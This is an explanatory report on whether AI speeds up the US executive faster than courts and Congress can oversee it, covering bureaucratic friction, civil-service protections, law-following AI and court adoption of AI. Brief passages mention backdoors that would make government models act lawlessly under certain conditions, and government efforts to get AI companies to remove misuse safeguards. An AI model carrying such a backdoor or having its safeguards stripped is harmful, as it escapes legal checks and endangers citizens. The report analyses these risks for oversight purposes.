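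The fear of losing in court slows agencies even when nobody sues. Caputo calls this part of a "scrutability tax", which consists of delay, expense and the documents agencies write to defend themselves. The law requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but the Environmental Protection Agency wrote 200 pages for the fine-particle limit. AI could make those pages much easier to produce, so one source of delay might shrink just as the risk in court grows.

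An increase in that risk could wipe out the time saved. Suppose a slow rule takes 36 months and has a 20 percent chance of being struck down, in which case the agency starts again with the same odds. The agency will need 45 months on average to get a rule that survives, not counting time in court. If AI cuts each attempt to 28 months but the chance of losing rises to about 38 percent, the average is still 45 months.

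This gives an agency a good reason to check AI's work when it wants a rule to last, but less reason when it wants to repeal one. A repeal usually takes effect while the case is pending, so a factory can emit more pollution in the meantime even if the court later restores the limit.

### Ways around the slow stages

Political leaders can often get what they want without making a rule. Executive orders need no public comment, and neither does a memo like the one that ended bond hearings for many detained immigrants. Officials also choose whom to investigate, and courts rarely review a decision not to investigate. An executive order can't change a statute, and the next president can cancel it, but leaders who use these powers skip most of the stages that made AI's effect on rulemaking small.

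Under Amdahl's law, AI can save a much larger share of the time for such actions. Suppose that cancelling a set of grants takes ten weeks, and that officials spend nine of them reading files to choose the grants. If AI makes the reading nine times faster, the whole action takes two weeks, or 80 percent less time. The same improvement cuts the time for the rule by 22 percent.

Emergency powers let a president act even faster. A president can declare a national emergency alone, but Congress usually needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end one that the president wants to keep. A fast-moving AI attack, like those O'Keefe and colleagues worry about in their Lawfare agenda, would give a president a reason and a legal basis for skipping the slow stages.

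The executive can also decide more easily than Congress to adopt AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI" without needing a vote. The president's orders now carry more weight in formerly independent agencies. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal.

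Ordering agencies to adopt AI doesn't ensure that they use it well. Presidents of both parties have issued such orders since 2020, yet nearly 60 percent of the federal AI uses whose status Brookings could determine in 2025 were in a pilot or an earlier stage. Technologists told Brookings that White House directives had given them cover to experiment, so the orders probably helped, but they didn't give agencies technical staff or modern computer systems.

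Staff cuts could force agencies to automate, but the 2025 cuts also made automation harder. Many of the government's AI specialists had joined less than a year earlier and were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss. Brookings could not determine how many left. It suspects employees are more reluctant to use AI when the administration presents it as a way to replace them.

A crisis could suddenly speed up the executive's adoption of AI. Forethought warns that the longer agencies delay, the more likely they are to adopt AI in a rush after a conspicuous failure, with less time for testing and security. Overseers might see slow progress for years, conclude that they have plenty of time, and then face a much faster executive within months.

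But crises speed up overseers too. When the pandemic closed offices in the spring of 2020, the Supreme Court began hearing arguments by telephone and the House of Representatives let absent members vote through colleagues. Both changes came within about two months, after many years in which neither institution had wanted them. A sudden increase in grant cancellations would be less obvious than a pandemic, though, and might not persuade judges or legislators that they faced an emergency too.

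### Whose inertia is greater?

The executive's use of AI is growing fast from a low base. According to Brookings, 21 agencies reported uses in 2023 and 41 did in 2025. In 2025, large agencies listed an average of 211 uses each, up from 114 in 2024, while small ones averaged five. These figures come from an inventory that covers only executive agencies, because the White House can't order judges or members of Congress to fill it in. They therefore can't show whether the executive is ahead of its overseers.

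The safeguards that should slow adoption don't always do so. More than 85 percent of the high-impact AI uses that agencies had deployed by 2025 lacked some of the information the budget office requires about reducing risks. Some agencies may have tested their systems without reporting it, but agencies still used the systems despite the missing paperwork.

Courts may stay slow even with new tools. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026) that a case can move only as fast as the judge can understand it, unless the judge gives up adequate oversight. They also expect lawyers on both sides to use AI to make more work for each other, as happened when documents became digital and lawyers used the larger volume of files to burden their opponents. Kapoor and Narayanan also make the inertia argument, which is similar, but here the delay affects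 the overseer. If the government's lawyers and their opponents both file longer arguments, the judge has more to read while the policy stays in force.

Averages also hide the parts of government that move fastest. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, and the inventory leaves the department out. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of its president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The reports don't establish that Claude made the operation faster, but no court or committee can stop a raid once it has begun.

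Forethought thinks power could shift within government without anyone planning it, because bodies that use AI well can handle more work and will gradually take on more responsibility. A legislature could also gain power this way if it adopted AI before the agencies it oversees did.

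## Is bureaucratic friction a check that automation would remove?

Automation would probably weaken bureaucratic friction, which limits leaders because they need many people to carry out their orders. That friction may not return once software does the staff's work. Institutional inertia only delays an agency's adoption of AI, so an agency that took until 2040 to automate would still have lost much of its friction by then.

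Bureaucratic friction slows the executive down, which gives courts and legislatures more time to act. It also produces leaks, which help them notice abuses sooner.

### How staff limit their leaders

Friction takes four main forms:

- **Refusal of unlawful orders.** American law protects officials who refuse to break it, and those who obey may face prosecution under a later president.
- **Slow compliance.** Officials can put off an order or interpret it narrowly. Rozenshtein, who once worked as a junior lawyer in the Justice Department, adds that they often don't know what the president wants.
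- **Leaks and whistleblowing.** Someone who learns of an abuse tells a journalist, an inspector general or Congress.
- **Discretion forced by scarce staff.** Prosecutors and agencies can't pursue every violation, so they have to choose.

Presidents have long complained about bureaucratic friction. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen".

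It takes only one person to expose a secret, but a leader can often give a refused order to someone else. The chance that at least one person speaks up is:

*chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose each person who knows about an illegal programme has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 87 percent. If AI does most of the work and only 10 people know, that chance falls to about 10 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, so a leader who picks all 200 for their loyalty faces a lower risk.

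A shortage of staff limits a government even when every official is obedient. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would pursue mainly serious cases. Suppose an agency can punish only one violation in a hundred, with a $10,000 fine, so that a violation costs the offender $100 on average. If AI lets the agency punish every violation, Congress would have to cut the fine to $100 to keep the average the same. Rozenshtein accepts that automated enforcement could be fairer, because it could treat identical violations the same way and might make fewer mistakes than people.

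### Officials as a check from inside

The German sociologist Max Weber studied how modern states came to depend on trained officials. O'Keefe and colleagues, in their Lawfare agenda, credit him with recognising that officials' partial independence from politicians is part of how modern government works, not an accident of its complexity. Caputo cites Weber for the point that expert administration can threaten democracy because ordinary citizens can't follow what the experts do. The two readings are compatible, since officials can use their knowledge to resist good leaders as well as bad ones.

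Two American law professors treat the civil service as part of the separation of powers. Neal Katyal argued in 2006 that, because Congress so often fails to check the president, agencies with overlapping duties and a protected civil service should do some of the checking from inside the executive branch. Jon Michaels describes a balance among the political appointees who run agencies, the career officials who work in them and the members of the public who take part in their decisions. Both theories depend on officials who can disagree without losing their jobs and leaders who can't manage without those officials.

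Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove leaders' need to rely on officials' judgment by acting as a "cognitive proxy" for the president. Developers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and officials would have to consult it before making a decision. White House staff would show the president a sample of its answers and correct the model when he disagreed. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most studious presidents can attend to only 20 or 30 issues, but the proxy would give an answer on every wetlands permit and organic food label.

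He expects the proxy to matter least in the White House, where aides already know the president's mind, and most in distant offices that rarely hear from him. In one of his examples, a model scores every asylum application, and the government could set it to reject or accept nearly everyone, depending on the president.

Goldsmith doubted that anyone could train such a model reliably, and asked about an American attack on a boat in September 2025. A commander had ordered a second strike, and Trump later said that he wouldn't have wanted it. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it if it caused him no trouble. If an expert on presidential power and the president disagree about what the president wanted, it is unclear which answer the model should learn.

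Rozenshtein replied that the model need only follow the president's wishes better than officials do. This is more convincing for routine decisions, on which officials get little guidance, than for a military strike. Goldsmith also pointed out that officials learn from each other by arguing about policy, and that a president might trust a well-chosen defence secretary's judgment more than a copy of the president's own. In that case the government might use several models, each trained on a different official. Rozenshtein agreed, but thought this would still strengthen the president's control.

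A different design would leave officials in place. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that presidents would gain more from a single model in the Oval Office that collects information from the whole government than from many copies of their opinions. Officials who delay an order rely partly on the president not finding out, and with such a model he could find out within hours. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, notes that most current limits on government AI come from executive orders or agency directives, which the president need not follow.

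### Soldiers in Seoul and the cost of following a suspect

Friction mattered in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Legislators got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. Forethought notes that some commanders had refused orders.

The refusals mattered because they gave a formal check time to work. The legislators needed only a few hours, but an army that carried out every order at once might have kept them out of the chamber. But one night is too little evidence to judge how often soldiers behave this way. Other troops went to the Assembly, and the legislators might have got in even if every commander had obeyed.

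Limits on staff have also protected people, though less visibly. In 2014 Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani compared the hourly cost of different ways of tracking a suspect, from officers following in cars to a GPS device or the suspect's own phone. The electronic methods were far cheaper, so police could follow many more people for much longer with the same budget. The high cost of surveillance had limited what police could do, even though nobody designed it as a safeguard.

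AI could reduce the number of people needed to analyse what surveillance collects. Rozenshtein says that 20 people using Project Maven, a military system that analyses video, can do work that once took 2,000. If the military kept all 2,000, they could analyse a hundred times as much video. Someone would still have to decide what to do about the results, so the proportional reduction in staff for a whole operation would be smaller.

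There is less evidence that leaders have used AI to watch their own staff. Rozenshtein said in his lecture that DOGE, the government's cost-cutting office, had used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. Several weeks later, he told Goldsmith that he was relying on press reports and didn't know how far DOGE had got. He thinks the same technology could search officials' messages for signs of disloyalty. This is probably feasible, but the DOGE episode doesn't show that anyone has done it.

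### Making officials easier to dismiss

American officials are losing some of their protection from dismissal, independently of AI. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A statute allowed presidents to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that this limit was unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

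The president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection on the same day. Chief Justice John Roberts defended the *Slaughter* ruling on democratic grounds, writing that subordinates are "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if presidents can remove them, as quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

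The ruling's effect on friction depends on which levels of officials it covers, since there are few commissioners and most orders pass through career staff. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was broad enough to give the president control over virtually all federal employees. An article in Lawfare interprets the decision as covering only the most senior officers, partly because Justice Neil Gorsuch described it that way in his concurrence, but acknowledges that the majority never says so.

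At least one trial judge has since refused to extend presidential power that far. In October 2026, Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, rejected the administration's claim that the Civil Service Reform Act, the 1978 law behind most federal job protections, usurps the president's power (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). Higher courts may disagree with him.

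The administration has also removed some career officials' protections by regulation. In February 2026 it created Schedule Policy/Career, a category of career jobs that influence policy. Agencies can dismiss people in these jobs at will, without appeal. In the Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the government says it wants to quickly remove people who perform badly, misbehave or obstruct democracy by "intentionally subverting Presidential directives", a ground aimed at slow compliance.

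On 3 June Trump moved about 8,000 jobs into the category, far fewer than the 50,000 the government had first estimated, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026). These jobs make up about 0.4 percent of the federal workforce, but moving them roughly triples the number of people a president can dismiss at will. Many of these workers run policy offices or oversee grants. FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* reports that others are chief information officers or work on AI, so they may be among the first to notice a new system doing something unlawful.

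Retaliation against whistleblowers remains illegal, but the employing agencies will now enforce the ban for these jobs instead of the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency, according to Office of Personnel Management (2026). An official who reports her own agency must therefore rely on that agency to protect her. The government's personnel director, Scott Kupor, said there would be no loyalty tests and that whistleblowers would keep their protections. The main federal employees' union expects people to stop reporting abuse because they fear for their jobs. Several groups are challenging the rule in court.

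AI would make these new powers more useful to a president. A leader who wants to dismiss an official for stalling has to discover that she is stalling and then find someone else to do her work. AI could help with both. If officials object less in 2027, it will also be hard to tell whether the cause is AI or fear of dismissal.

### The case against friction

Friction slows good orders as well as bad ones. The Office of Personnel Management argues that voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and that officials who resist it are undemocratic. It also disputes that strong job protection is an old American tradition. The Pendleton Act of 1883 stopped politicians from handing out the jobs it covered as rewards, but it left managers mostly free to dismiss people. Federal employees couldn't appeal a dismissal outside their agency until the 1940s, when Congress gave that right to veterans.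 About 94 percent of the 40,500 public comments on the rule opposed it, although the commenters were not a representative sample of voters.

Some people who have worked for Democrats also think American government has too much friction. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor who advised Michigan's governor, argues that procedures meant to make agencies accountable often make them ineffective, and that well-funded interests are best placed to exploit them. For example, a polluting company gains from every month a new limit is delayed. Jennifer Pahlka, who worked on technology in the Obama White House, blames layers of rules and approvals when public services fail even though politicians and officials both want them to succeed.

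Bagley and Pahlka object mainly to procedure, so one can agree with them and still want officials to refuse unlawful orders. AI that sorted applications or filled in forms could remove much of the delay they complain about without taking away an official's right to refuse. But in practice, when a government automates a task to save time, it also removes the person who might have objected to it.

Friction can also hide responsibility. When a decision passes through ten offices, each can blame the others, and voters don't know whom to punish. Caputo uses "scrutability" to mean how easily outsiders can understand a government decision, which includes being able to identify the responsible official. He thinks that *Slaughter* makes responsibility clearer by concentrating it in the president, but that the Court's recent rulings as a whole sacrifice too much expertise.

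Friction does not always help overseers. When OpenAI's board, which oversaw the company, dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the staff's threat to leave forced it to reinstate him. At My Lai and Abu Ghraib, people carried out the abuses, and others exposed them only afterwards.

Much of this disagreement is about which mistakes are worse. In an ordinary year, friction probably does more harm than good, because most of what it delays is lawful and some of it is urgent. It is mainly useful in rare events like the night in Seoul, when a few hours of hesitation may protect a constitution. Rozenshtein suggests asking how one would feel if an opponent had the same power.

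### Replacing friction on purpose

A government that automated its work could try to keep the useful parts of friction by writing them into law.

| Form of friction | Possible substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of unlawful orders | AI that refuses them, or a rule that several people must approve | Someone has to decide what the law forbids |
| Slow compliance | A waiting period before actions that are hard to reverse | Leaders can claim an emergency |
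| Leaks and whistleblowing | Automatic reports to overseers | The executive may control what the system reports |
| Scarce staff | Caps on automated enforcement, or lower penalties | Congress has to pass them, probably over a veto |

Some of these substitutes resemble measures that have already worked, such as the 30-day delay that let judges block Trump's citizenship order before it took effect. A law could require the same delay before an agency cancels grants or dismisses most of its staff. Forethought proposes requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons and limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command.

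Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. Under *Slaughter*, a president could dismiss members who disagreed with him, but that might leave the commission with too few members to act, which would stop both abuses and ordinary work.

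Deliberate friction can be far more precise than the accidental kind, because a legislature can slow down dangerous actions without delaying pension payments. It is also easier to abolish, because a president can waive a waiting period or persuade Congress to repeal it. Presidents could not abolish accidental friction this way, because it came from needing thousands of people to run a government.

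### Who decides what the law requires?

The most ambitious substitute is law-following AI, which would refuse instructions that break the law, even from its legitimate user. Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why an elected president with a lawful AI would resemble a dictator. Rozenshtein answered that "lawful" was "doing a lot of work", because nobody yet knows how to build such a system reliably.

Even a very capable system would often have no settled law to follow. American appeals courts, for example, have disagreed about whether the government may detain immigrants without bond. A law-following AI at Immigration and Customs Enforcement might have had to refuse to hold someone without bond in Illinois but hold the same person in Texas. When the policy began in July 2025, the AI would have had to guess how courts would rule. South Korea's commanders faced the same difficulty, since the Constitutional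 Court didn't remove Yoon from office until April 2025.

One open question Forethought lists is how an AI system should judge that an action is likely to be illegal. Any answer will produce false alarms. Suppose officials give an AI system 10,000 orders, 500 of them unlawful, and it refuses 90 percent of the unlawful orders and 5 percent of the lawful ones. It will refuse 450 orders correctly and 475 by mistake. Officials would soon demand a way to override it, and whoever could approve an override would decide what the law required.

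The executive's own lawyers are the obvious candidates to decide which orders an AI system should refuse as illegal. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel already issues opinions that guide the rest of the executive. But O'Keefe and colleagues warn in their Lawfare agenda that presidents increasingly use these opinions to shield legally doubtful actions, and a system that deferred to them could refuse very little that a president wanted. Judges would be more independent, but waiting for one to settle each dispute would bring back the delay the system was meant to avoid. It might therefore be better to limit automatic refusal to a few clear cases. Forethought suggests that, at a minimum, governments could forbid their AI to help undermine the constitutional order, although it admits that this too would be hard to assess.

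Law-following AI would also fail to stop some abuses that people now resist. Officials sometimes delay a legal order because they think it cruel or foolish, but the AI would carry it out at once.

A president who disliked the system's refusals could try to change the model. Government staff can retrain a model like Llama themselves, since Meta has published it. With other models they need the developer's help, but O'Keefe and colleagues report that the government has tried to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against misuse. The same researchers also worry about backdoors, hidden instructions that would make a model behave lawlessly under certain conditions. A single update could change how a model answers in every office that uses it, whereas replacing thousands of stubborn officials takes time and attracts attention.

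For ordinary regulation, Caputo proposes that an agency go through a new legal process before making any update that changes a system enough to amend the rule it applies. Opponents could object before the change took effect, as they can with a written rule. This would work only if outsiders learned of the update, which makes it a poor fit for secret military and intelligence systems.

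## How have courts adopted or restricted AI?

Most court systems with rules on AI let judges use it to prepare cases but not to decide them. Judges have adopted AI cautiously, while lawyers and litigants can use it to give courts more to read. A court that adopts AI could therefore still fall behind. Whether AI speeds up checking less than action, as the argument's second premise claims, depends on how both courts and the people who file in them use it.

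### What judges may do with AI

Schneier and Sanders (2025) report in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that a Colombian judge in 2023 became the first to use AI publicly to help make a ruling. A year later Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, began asking AI for a second opinion on the plain meaning of words. China already had national rules by then, but most other court systems wrote theirs later. None of the rules below lets AI decide a case.

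| Court system | Date of rules | Research | Summaries | Drafts of rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | July 2025 (interim) | Left to courts and judges | Left to courts and judges | Left to courts and judges |
| England and Wales | October 2025 | Discouraged | Yes | Not among the suggested uses |
| Brazil | March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the judge supervises and finishes them |
| Kerala, India (trial courts) | July 2025 | Approved tools only | Approved tools only | No AI for findings or judgments |
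| China | December 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for reference |

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published guidelines on using AI in courts and tribunals in December 2025. They cover principles such as human oversight and accountability, but no court has to follow them.

The American guidance went to all federal judges and their staff on 31 July 2025. In a letter to the Senate, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) explained that a task force had written it to allow experiments while the judiciary works on permanent rules. The task force advises judges not to delegate decisions to AI, to verify everything it produces, and to take extreme care with new legal questions. It also advises them to consider whether to disclose that they used AI. Schneier and Sanders note that a judge may have no duty to disclose this, just as a judge may discuss a case with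 colleagues without mentioning it. They don't object to judges choosing their own tools but worry about one company's product spreading through a whole judiciary.

American state courts make their own rules on AI. New York's interim policy of October 2025 covers all judges and staff, even when they do official work on personal devices, according to CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*. The Judicial Council of California (2025) adopted a rule on generative AI, effective 1 September 2025. The council's model policy lets a court ban generative AI entirely or permit it with restrictions, but it doesn't apply to judges when they are deciding cases.

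The strictest rules in the table come from the High Court of Kerala, in southern India. It requires trial courts to keep a record of every use of AI, which could help an appeals court work out how an error got into a case. The High Court later told trial courts to use speech recognition software to transcribe witness testimony, so it objects to particular uses of AI, not to AI in general.

China's Supreme People's Court wants judges to use AI widely, but its rules require people to make the decisions. It also wants software to warn when a judgment differs from those in similar cases. This could make rulings more consistent, but it gives court leaders a way to watch individual judges. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so speeding them up would do little to check those in power.

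### How much American judges use it

The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). Jaitley, Linna and colleagues believe theirs is the first survey of AI use by a random sample of federal judges. In December 2025 they wrote to 502 of the 1,738 judges then serving, and 112 replied (22.3 percent). Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) gives the main results.

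| Answer | Share of judges who replied |
|---|---|
| Has used at least one AI tool in judicial work | More than 60% |
| Uses AI tools at work weekly or daily | 22.4% |
| Uses AI for legal research | 30% |
| Uses AI to review documents | 15.5% |
| Permits or encourages AI in chambers | 33.3% |
| Formally prohibits it | About 20% |
| Has no official policy | 24.1% |
| Says the court administration offers no AI training | 45.5% |

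Reed Smith's *Live from Judicial Orbit* reports a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but this covers only random sampling error. The 390 judges who didn't answer are a larger source of uncertainty. The true share of AI users in the sample could be anywhere from about 14 percent, if none of those judges had ever used AI at work, to about 91 percent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong views on AI in either direction were probably more willing to reply. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeals courts.

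Research is the most common use in the survey, although the guidance for judges in England and Wales discourages it. But that guidance is mainly about general chatbots, which can invent cases, while the American judges mostly preferred tools built for lawyers, such as Westlaw's, which search a database of real cases. These tools can still misdescribe a case, so judges have to read the case themselves.

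About 40 percent of the judges said that others in their chambers used AI for research, a larger share than said they did so themselves. A judge's ban or permission therefore applies to several people, some of them students who stay for a few months.

The National Center for State Courts asked judges it had identified as early adopters about generative AI, and all of them used it. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that they found it most helpful for administrative work such as planning courses and drafting speeches, though some also used it to summarise long filings or draft written work. Because the center chose early adopters, their answers can't show how common AI use is among judges generally.

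Neither survey shows that judges decide cases sooner. A judge who saves an afternoon on a speech may spend it on a pending case, but most long delays in American courts come from stages that a research tool does little to shorten, such as collecting evidence and waiting for a trial date.

### Two withdrawn orders

In July 2025 two federal trial judges withdrew orders that contained AI errors. Neals (2025) described the first case in a letter. An intern in his New Jersey chambers had used ChatGPT for research on a securities lawsuit, although both Neals and the intern's law school banned this. The court published the draft by mistake on 30 June. The draft stayed on the record for three weeks, until defence lawyers wrote to point out the errors.

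The second order bears more directly on oversight because it temporarily blocked a state law. Judge Henry Wingate issued it on 20 July against a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public education. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had drafted the order with Perplexity, an AI search tool, using public documents from the case. The state's lawyers asked for corrections, and Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it.

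According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the orders misquoted state law, named people who had nothing to do with the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

Both judges blamed their staff's failure to follow the usual process more than they blamed AI. Each wrote that his chambers puts every draft through several reviews, including software that checks citations, and that this draft had skipped them. They may well be right, and a clerk can also publish the wrong file without AI. But outsiders learned of these two cases only because the other side's lawyers read the orders closely and complained. Probably nobody would have complained about such an error in a default judgment, where the losing side never appears in court.

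Neals had told staff about his AI ban only verbally, so he put it in writing and tightened the review of opinions. Wingate did not announce a ban, but he now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. His staff must also print each cited case and attach it to the final draft. Wingate's remedy is probably the better protection, since Neals's intern had ignored a ban, but it uses up some of the time that AI saves.

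Each judge also removed the faulty order from public view, to stop people from relying on it. The clerk's offices kept copies, and Wingate's order is still public as an attachment to a later motion. Removing the orders made it harder for others to see what AI had got wrong.

Congress then checked the courts, which was unusual in a year when it did little to check the executive. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October. He released their answers 17 days later, as Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reported. In the committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he argues that judges should not excuse errors by blaming an intern or a clerk, because a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal.

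### More for courts to read

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with invented citations and other AI errors in filings. It held fewer than 200 decisions in May 2025 and more than 1,000 by the spring of 2026. Some of the growth probably comes from judges and opposing lawyers learning what to look for. The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

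The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts does not systematically track invented citations in court filings, and it publishes figures on sanctions against lawyers only for bankruptcy cases. Judges can already deter invented citations by fining a lawyer or litigant for a careless filing, or by referring a lawyer to the state bar for discipline.

A thousand bad filings worldwide is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of civil cases that American federal courts alone receive each year. Courts lose more time checking filings that turn out to be sound, because a clerk can't tell in advance which ones those are. If a brief cites 30 cases and a clerk takes two minutes to look up each one, the check takes an hour whether or not the brief contains an error. Citation software can do much of this quickly, but someone still has to read the cases to see whether they support the argument.

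One speaker at a panel reported in Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* predicted that AI would increase litigation by making legal work cheaper. He added that federal filings had already grown 346 percent since 2004. This can't be true of civil cases in the trial courts, which received about 280,000 in 2004 and have never come near the 1.25 million or so a year that such growth would mean. The prediction may still be right, because people who could not afford a lawyer can now get a chatbot to draft a complaint.

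People without lawyers use AI in court, and they account for more than half of the cases in Charlotin's database. That share doesn't show that AI caused them to sue, since many would have filed anyway with a worse complaint, and lawyers are better placed to catch an invented citation before a judge does. A rise in such lawsuits since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would not prove it either, because other things also changed. The detention memo of July 2025 alone led to tens of thousands of habeas petitions, which people had reason to file regardless of AI.

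A better test would compare types of case. If AI is the cause, lawsuits by people without lawyers should have grown most in cases where a chatbot can produce a usable complaint from a few facts, such as disputes over credit report errors, and much less in cases where the claimant needs a medical expert. Researchers would also have to look at what happens after a case begins, because a court could receive the same number of lawsuits as before and still have far more to read if each litigant files twice as many motions.

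Even a proven increase in claims would do some good. Some of the new claims would have merit, and some would be against the government, so AI would help people bring unlawful government actions before a judge. But courts with no extra capacity would take longer to decide everyone's cases, including those with merit.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents themselves to become "consumers of law" that make contracts and go to court to enforce them on behalf of their users. He is writing about systems much more capable than today's, and he acknowledges that agents would face large legal obstacles to suing. If agents could sue, people's time and patience would no longer limit the number of lawsuits.

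### Brazil, where both sides use AI

Brazil is the fullest test so far of what happens when judges and lawyers both adopt AI. Its courts started early, and by 2023 the National Council of Justice, which oversees them, had counted more than 100 AI projects. The courts use AI to group similar cases, find precedents and prepare drafts for judges to edit, and lawyers use it to write petitions.

The council also publishes national statistics every year. The last column below divides the backlog by the number of cases closed that year.

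| Year | New cases (millions) | Closed (millions) | Pending at year end (millions) | Years needed to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 | 35 | 77 | 2.2 |
| 2020 | 26 | 28 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 32 | 30 | 81 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 35 | 35 | 84 | 2.4 |
| 2024 | 39 | 45 | 81 | 1.8 |

The backlog doesn't change by exactly the difference between new and closed cases, because courts reopen some cases and correct their records.

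Courts and litigants sped up by about the same amount between 2019 and 2024. Closed cases and new cases both rose by less than a third, and the backlog grew slightly. Measured from 2020, closed cases rose by about 60 percent and new cases by about 50 percent, which could be used to argue that AI transformed the courts. But 2019 is the more sensible baseline, because the pandemic had cut both filings and judgments in 2020.

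Another explanation for the sharp improvement in 2024 is a change in the rules on tax suits. Suits by governments to collect unpaid taxes made up nearly a third of all pending cases in 2023, and many had stalled because officials could not find the debtor or anything to seize. In December 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could dismiss small tax suits. Two months later the council told judges to end those for less than 10,000 reais that had made no useful progress for a year. Courts then closed millions of tax cases. AI may have helped to find them, but judges could close them only because the rules had changed.

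AI can't explain all the growth in new cases. A little under half of the increase between 2020 and 2024 came before the end of 2022, when hardly any lawyers had used a chatbot. Much of that early growth was probably recovery from the pandemic. The later growth is consistent with AI making petitions cheaper to prepare, but the national totals can't separate this from other causes, such as electronic filing and firms that recruit clients for thousands of nearly identical claims.

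The backlog at Brazil's Supreme Court fell in 2025 to its lowest level in more than 30 years, but it had been shrinking since long before the court used AI, because in 2007 the court began to refuse appeals that raise no question of general importance. The power to turn cases away sped up the court more than any software is known to have done, and most trial courts don't have it.

Most of the cases in the table are ordinary disputes over debts, wages, taxes and benefits, so they provide little evidence of how fast Brazilian courts can stop an unlawful government action. But they are evidence against the idea that overseers can catch up simply by adopting AI. Brazilian courts adopted it earlier than most and closed many more cases, yet they had roughly as many pending at the end of 2024 as five years earlier.

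### Three years without a rule on AI evidence

American federal courts have been slow to make rules about AI in their courtrooms. A committee of judges and lawyers, chaired by New York judge Jesse Furman, has studied AI evidence since 2023.

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a gap the committee found in the existing rules. Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to have used reliable methods, but it may not apply when police identify a suspect with facial recognition software and the officer who testifies only ran the program. The officer isn't an expert, and nobody can cross-examine the software. A proposed Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence like this to be as reliable as an expert's testimony.

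The proposal would check the executive, because prosecutors could use the gap in the rules on AI evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that such evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice casting the only vote against, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

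The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that it received more than 70 written comments on the proposal and heard testimony at two hearings. Many objections concerned the phrase "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the phrase, taken literally, would cover a computer printout. Trial lawyers feared that the rule would cover phone location data and security camera footage, which courts routinely admit. Other critics thought that poorer litigants could not afford the experts the rule would require.

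In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only "artificial intelligence", as defined in a 2020 statute, and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases. It then decided to study the new version further instead of publishing it. At a meeting in Boston on 15 October, invited experts still struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

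The committee has a second draft rule for deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images that look genuine. A party who claims that a video is fake would first have to produce some evidence. The other side would then have to show that the video is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than courts normally apply.

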